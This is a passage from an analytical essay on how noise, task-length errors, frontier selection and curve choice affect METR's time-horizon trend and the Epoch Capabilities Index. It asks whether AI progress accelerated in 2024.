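Some errors don't affect the slope of the trend. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer, according to Kwa. METR also thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does such work daily. If every task is 25% too long, every horizon is too, so the line on the logarithmic chart moves up by about a third of a doubling and its slope stays the same.

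Kwa's post also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. At the paper's rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have grown 2.4-fold. The gap is 1.3 doublings, nearly twice the standard error of the difference between two horizons, so noise could explain some of it but probably not all. The long-run slope may have been measured well and still have predicted the following nine months poorly.

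### The revision of January 2026

METR inadvertently tested the argument when it changed its tasks. It removed 15 of the original 170, added 73 and edited 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved to different testing software, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

The table shows the six models that had the longest time horizon when they came out and for which METR's post gives both estimates. The last column gives the doubling time from a line fitted to the new estimates of the other five models, leaving out the one in that row. The doubling time with all six is 137 days.

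| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change in doublings | Doubling time without this model (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 | 112 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 | 151 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 | 136 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 | 140 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 | 138 |

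The changes to individual estimates are about as large as expected from the old error bars. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. But the changes follow a pattern, with estimates falling for both old models and rising for all four recent ones. On a line fitted to these six models, the doubling time falls from 172 days to 137, and the two GPT-4 estimates account for nearly three quarters of the drop.

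Leaving out the newest model changes the doubling time by a day. Leaving out either version of GPT-4 changes it by 14 to 25 days. People tend to argue about the latest point on the chart, but the rate since 2023 depends more on how well METR measured two models that are now years old. (METR's own line has eleven models, including several from 2024, so each one matters less there.)

For its own fits, METR reports these doubling times:

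| Models included | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The unchanged 196-day doubling time is weaker support for Kwa than it looks. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because those models would have needed a different scaffold, so the new trend line since 2019 reuses their old estimates. These three models have the most influence on the slope because they are furthest from the others in time.

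A sixfold error in METR's measurement of GPT-2 would also have a small but not negligible effect on the trend. Kwa says it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Using only the first and last models, GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 15.2 times in the first case and 12.6 times in the second, a difference of about a sixth. A line fitted to all the models would change less than that.

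The shorter fits moved much more. One doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means 26% more doublings a year, and another fell from 109 to 89, which means 23% more. The new estimate of 131 days is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211. METR notes that this interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks were also in the old set, so the shift is larger than chance in the choice of tasks should produce. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the line now measures a slightly different thing.

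The new testing software explains little of it. METR ran three models on the new tasks under both systems and got nearly the same horizons, for example 116 and 119 minutes for o3.

One commentator's post, *METR Time Horizons*, interprets the revision as a large acceleration, with horizons growing about tenfold a year (a doubling every 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that other measures also sped up in 2024, so the change is unlikely to be purely a product of METR's tasks. The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence, because the fit since 2024 covers the shortest period and its result moved by almost a fifth when METR changed some of the tasks.

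### Why the newest horizons are probably too long

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry described several errors in the time horizons that are small for old models and large for the latest ones, so they bias the slope of the trend.

METR had already corrected one of them. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that made every success curve a little too shallow. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made the trend line slightly too steep. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, and had less effect on older ones. The figures in the tables above predate this correction.

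A second source of error is noise in the task lengths. Barry compared repeated timings of the same task and found that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four.

Noise of this kind makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high. Suppose 20 tasks all truly take six hours, but METR estimates 12 hours for half of them and three hours for the rest. A model that solves half of the tasks labeled 12 hours appears to have a 12-hour horizon, though those tasks take six. Further down the scale, tasks with labels that are too long mix with tasks whose labels are too short, so the errors partly cancel. At the top, the overestimates aren't offset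 by underestimates of even longer tasks.

Barry tried two ways of measuring the effect of noise in the task lengths. He capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. He also added noise to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The noise had no substantial effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. He stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain and that the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

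Using the rounded horizons that Lee gives for GPT-4 (4 minutes), GPT-5 (3 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours), the correction has very different effects on a long period and a short one:

| Period | Doublings, as measured | Doublings, after the correction | Months per doubling, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 (35 months) | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 and 5.1 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (6 months) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 and 4.5 |

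The error makes progress look about 10% too fast over three years and about 50% too fast over the last six months, which is enough to make a steady trend appear to accelerate.

METR has timed people on few of its tasks of eight hours or more. It had human times for six of 14 before the revision and five of 31 after it. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR consistently over- or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa argues that this matters little for the long-run trend because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Even an error that grew steadily with length, until the longest tasks were estimated at twice their true length, would stretch that scale by less than a tenth. This is a good answer for the trend since 2019 as a whole, but it doesn't cover the 2025 acceleration,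 because that year the leading models moved from tasks with mostly measured lengths to tasks with mostly estimated ones.

The shape of the success curve adds to the uncertainty. Language models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its results had only improved. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. The version that best predicted unseen groups of tasks gives all models the same slope (β), and by Barry's figures it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

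A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks at which this model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry found no sign of memorisation in simple checks and suspects that the drop reflects the influence of a small number of tasks. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

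Barry's corrections overlap, so they should not be added together. When he applied the noise correction to four different curves, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, a much narrower range than before. All four are well within METR's interval for the model, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. But the interval describes errors that are equally likely in either direction, and most of his corrections lower the estimate.

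### What fitting only frontier models does

METR's trend line includes only models that set a record, and a model is more likely to set one if its time horizon is overestimated. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 may be an example. On the old tasks, its time horizon was 8.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for the March version. When METR measured both again on the new tasks, the gap shrank to 3.6 minutes versus 3.5.

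The excess steepens the trend only if it grows. Suppose horizons truly double 2.8 times a year, METR's rate since 2023, and each estimate has an independent error of half a doubling. With five releases a year, the average record-setting model's estimated horizon is about 0.15 doublings, or 11%, too long. With 20 releases a year, more models are close to the front at any time, and the excess rises to about 0.45 doublings, or 36%.

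If the field had gone from five competitive releases a year to 20 over three years, the growing overestimate from selecting records would have added 0.3 doublings to a trend of more than eight, making the measured rate less than 4% too fast. Errors that the models share would make this bias smaller. Selecting records is a minor problem on this chart because progress has been fast compared with the noise.

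METR says that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models, that it prioritizes models it needs for risk assessments, and that it sometimes skips a release. A summer 2026 copy of its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. These gaps make the trend line less certain, but they would bias it only if METR tended to leave out models with disappointing results. Its stated policy is to publish every estimate it can stand behind for a public model.

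METR also chooses each model's scaffold on a separate group of tasks before the main test, which avoids the bias of picking the best of several set-ups on the test questions. Selection still affects the tasks themselves. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models may manage in a year or two, and he accepts that this could favour some models over others.

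### Other models of the same data

METR's curve assumes that each doubling in task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by estimating the relationship between length and difficulty from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They found that the assumption is nearly true for most lengths but not between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. A jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

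They tested their versions on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their estimates scored better than the single-β version of METR's method on all 12 measures, though the gains came largely from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. These models are mostly from the GPT-4 period, and the rate since 2023 is sensitive to errors in their horizons.

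Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. These scores, once stretched and shifted to the scale of METR's chart, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. METR's line may therefore track the growth in ability well but have misleading units in the middle of its range. The relationship between difficulty and minutes could curve again for tasks longer than a day, but nobody has the data to check.

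A straight line on a logarithmic chart is also a choice. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the results and found that they described the past about equally well. One was the ordinary exponential, which gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Two others allow growth to speed up, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling. Their forecasts are quite different:

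| Growth curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (can accelerate) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The 2025 paper extrapolated the slower trend since 2019 to a one-month horizon in 2030. Exponential fits therefore give dates more than a year apart, depending on which models they include.

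Kwa replied to Moss that the other curves would fit badly once the models from 2019 onwards were included. Moss added the older data and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them had trouble with a visible bend in the trend. METR reports on its page that an exponential fits the horizons much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola does, but Moss compared the exponential with different alternatives. His result is expected, since a change in the growth rate is much harder to detect in noisy data than the rate itself.

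Moss also claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success are about ten times too long. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR disputed this, and the statistician's own model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Both models depend on a guess about how much of the spread in task difficulty is real and how much is noise in the human times. An error in that guess would mainly shift the level of the trend. In Moss's tables, that shift delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months.

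### Past 16 hours

By the spring of 2026, METR had few tasks long enough to measure the leading models. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes excited talk online after the result that AI was "taking off".

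When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its results give almost no information about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The estimate then depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve, and its uncertainty interval extends very far upward. Because such a point is also at the end of the series, it strongly influences a trend line that treats it like any other point, even though METR can't estimate it precisely.

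METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

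The longer tasks should make the newest horizons depend less on the shape of a fitted curve. But Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, and Barry found noise in estimated lengths the hardest error to measure. Adding open-ended tasks also changes the mix of tasks. METR changed the mix on a smaller scale in January, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by 34 days without any change in the models.

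## Noise and selection in the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's trend is based on one set of tasks, mostly in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, in subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, into a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

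### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a large α, so it separates similar models well but soon becomes too easy. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains that questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range of models, but few of them are at the right difficulty for any one model, so the results are noisier.

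The index does not require every model to be tested on every benchmark. If one model has taken both an old test and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is, and this links models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven per model. They left out models with fewer than four scores. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The fit does not use release dates.

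The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for the public version, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points. The paper's rate for record-setting models, 0.55 units a year, is about 13 points a year on the public scale.

### What pooling removes

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with 500 questions and a slope of 1. The standard error of the score is 2.2 percentage points, or 2.1 points on the index. At a score of 95%, the standard error would be 4.9 index points, because the index, like log-odds, changes more per percentage point near 100%. If a model has seven scores near 50%, each with an independent error of 2.1 index points, the error of the pooled estimate is about 0.8 index points.

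An easy draw of questions does even less harm, because it raises every model's score and the program gives the benchmark a lower difficulty.

Adding benchmarks to the index does not reduce a bias that pushes every score in the same direction. If each of the seven scores is the best of three equally good attempts with independent errors, each is about 1.8 index points too high on average, and so is the pooled estimate. Ho and colleagues introduce some of this bias by keeping a model's highest score when it has several on a benchmark from different test settings. Some of that gain is real, since a setting may allow longer reasoning, but some is luck. The bias steepens the trend if newer models have more settings to choose from.

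Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers inflate scores by training for particular benchmarks or reporting only flattering results. They split recent benchmarks by whether any leading developer had published a score on them, and estimated capabilities separately from each group. Models looked 0.12 units better on the benchmarks that developers report, or two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the whole gap had built up over two years, it would explain at most 0.06 of the 0.55 units of progress per year. But the test can't detect training that raises scores on both groups, such as heavy practice on all sorts of coding problems.

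### How uncertain one model's number is

Epoch publishes a 90% interval for nearly every model. The table gives some of these intervals from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. The last column converts each interval's width into months of progress, assuming progress of 6 points a year for GPT-4 and 14 for the others.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
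| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their values are fixed. This probably helps explain why the intervals are narrowest for models between 130 and 150. If the scale is stretched slightly too far, models near the two fixed points barely move, while those far above them all move up a lot and those far below all move down a lot.

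Differences between neighbouring records are often much smaller than these intervals. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5's by 0.3. The order can also change as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier edition of the index, which included models up to December 2025, but is 0.3 points behind in the September 2026 edition.

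The yearly rise is much larger than this noise. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 25.8 points, four times the width of Claude Fable 5's interval.

### Drawing the frontier line

Epoch draws the frontier by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is fitted to 13 records and rises by 14 points a year. Leaving out the first or last record changes the slope by at most 0.3 points a year.

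Models that set records tend to have been lucky, as on any leaderboard. On 1 September 2026 the top four models were within 1.5 points of each other, and the leader's score had a standard error of about two points. If four models were equally good and had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about two points too high on average. If there had been no such excess in September 2024, it would account for a little over one point of the 14-point annual rise. The true share is probably smaller because many of the errors are shared between models.

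Developers also release models more often than they used to, which can look like faster progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks.

A chart of the best available model on each day rises in steps, one for each record. Suppose developers' true capability rises by a steady 10 points a year. With one release a year, the chart is on average five points behind true capability. With a release every seven weeks, it is 0.7 points behind. Switching to the more frequent releases raises the chart by an average of 4.3 points, even though progress is no faster. If the switch happened halfway through a four-year chart, the fitted line would be about 1.6 points a year too steep.

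### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, checked whether its answer depended on how it built the series. It prepared the data in four ways:

| Series | What it contains | Effect of more frequent releases |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Busy periods supply more points |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants drop out |
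| Daily best | The current record on every day | The staircase lags less, so progress looks faster |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between each record and the next | The flat stretches disappear |

The interpolated series addresses the staircase problem and gives every day equal weight, regardless of how many models came out around it. It doesn't remove luck from the records, because its straight lines still connect the same points.

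Epoch fitted eight curves to each series. One was a straight line, and two allowed the slope to change, either at a single date or between reasoning and other models. The other five bend upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than the fit to past data, because a flexible curve can follow the noise in past data.

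Epoch tested the curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of building the series. But several upward-bending curves predicted about as well, so it is unclear from the data how fast the growth rate is changing.

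The fourth measure, built from the machine-learning coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that the test's limits of five attempts and no outside tools differ from the conditions in which developers have been training models. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

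Analyses of the index alone give these rates:

| Analysis | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Where the rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, converted from their units | 8 | 16 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 | 14 | Between non-reasoning and reasoning models |

The later rates don't show that progress has slowed from 15.5 points a year to 14, because the 90% interval for the 15.5 estimate is 13 to 18, which includes 14. The analysis behind that estimate also joined its two trend lines at the break, so the slope of the second line included the one-off jump of nearly five points that came with the first reasoning models. The newer analysis gives reasoning models a separate line that starts after the jump.

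The date and size of the speed-up are also uncertain. With resampled data, the break fell anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. A search for the best date to bend a line will usually find some bend. When Ho and colleagues ran their search on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend combining a positive result with other evidence.

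The slow early rate depends heavily on GPT-4, which is the first of the ten records on the line for non-reasoning models and came almost a year before the second. The line rises by 6.4 points a year. With the other models unchanged, the slope would be 8.8 if GPT-4's true value were at the bottom of its interval and 4.7 if it were at the top. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 points a year, although the remaining records cover only February 2024 to February 2025.

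GPT-4's score may be too high. The June 2023 version scores 4.3 points lower on the index than the March version that set the record, and their intervals overlap. Overestimating a record at the start of a series makes the early rate look too slow, which exaggerates any later acceleration. Still, 14 points a year is faster than any of these alternatives, so the evidence for some acceleration is much better than the evidence that the rate doubled.

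### A distortion common to both charts

Epoch notes that the 2024 acceleration in its index is consistent with a similar one in METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's score on their capability scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85). The two measures use different methods and seem to support each other.

Critics reply that both could be distorted in the same way. Benchmark makers build tests to distinguish current models, and since 2024 many of those tests have needed long reasoning, mathematics or code, which reasoning models are especially good at. As an index adds more of these tests, it increasingly measures what the newest models do best, even if nobody cheats.

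Suppose reasoning skill improves by 16 points a year and everything else by 8, and neither rate ever changes. If reasoning makes up a fifth of what the benchmarks measure, an index of the two rises by 9.6 points a year. If its share grows to four fifths, the index rises by 14.4. The trend is now 50% steeper, although neither skill is improving any faster. (The real index has no explicit weights, but newer models get their numbers mainly from newer benchmarks, so it can shift in a similar way.)

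The dates fit this explanation. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out on or after 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch's best estimate of the break, and none came out in the four months before. The dates are this close partly by luck, because the break could be many months earlier or later, and testers can run older models on new benchmarks.

Time horizons could bend for a related reason. METR's task set combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If the long tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would appear to speed up once the leading models had mastered the short ones. Each chart would then bend where easy tests give way to hard ones, and their agreement would be weak evidence about progress itself.

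Statistical checks on noise can't rule out the objection that the index's benchmarks over-represent the same skills. Epoch's resampling shows how much the trend line might vary by chance. Ho and colleagues also removed random groups of benchmarks 100 times, and the rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. That is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend. But if most of the benchmarks over-represent the same skills, most random selections of them will too.

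The spacing of the scale is also an assumption about measurement, not a source of noise. Under the S-shaped curve, a rise from 70% to 95% on a benchmark counts for about twice as much capability as a rise from 50% to 75%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which counts the two rises equally and fitted the scores about as well. The scores alone therefore don't determine how far apart two models are, and a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on those distances.

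A single number does predict most scores, which is the best reply to the critics. Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Claude models, which did better than predicted on coding and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild, separates four abilities, including "Legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). That supports the critics' claim that old and new benchmarks measure somewhat different things, although four of the model's ten runs settled on a second solution.

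Epoch's mathematics index is some evidence against the critics' view, because it covers only one subject and still shows the acceleration. But it also combines an older, easier test with newer, harder ones, so the acceleration could come from combining them. Progress on WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, was steady, as the critics would expect.

Epoch attributes that steady line to developers not having trained models for such conditions. It adds that the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. On this account, the acceleration is real but may be limited to the skills that most of the benchmarks test.
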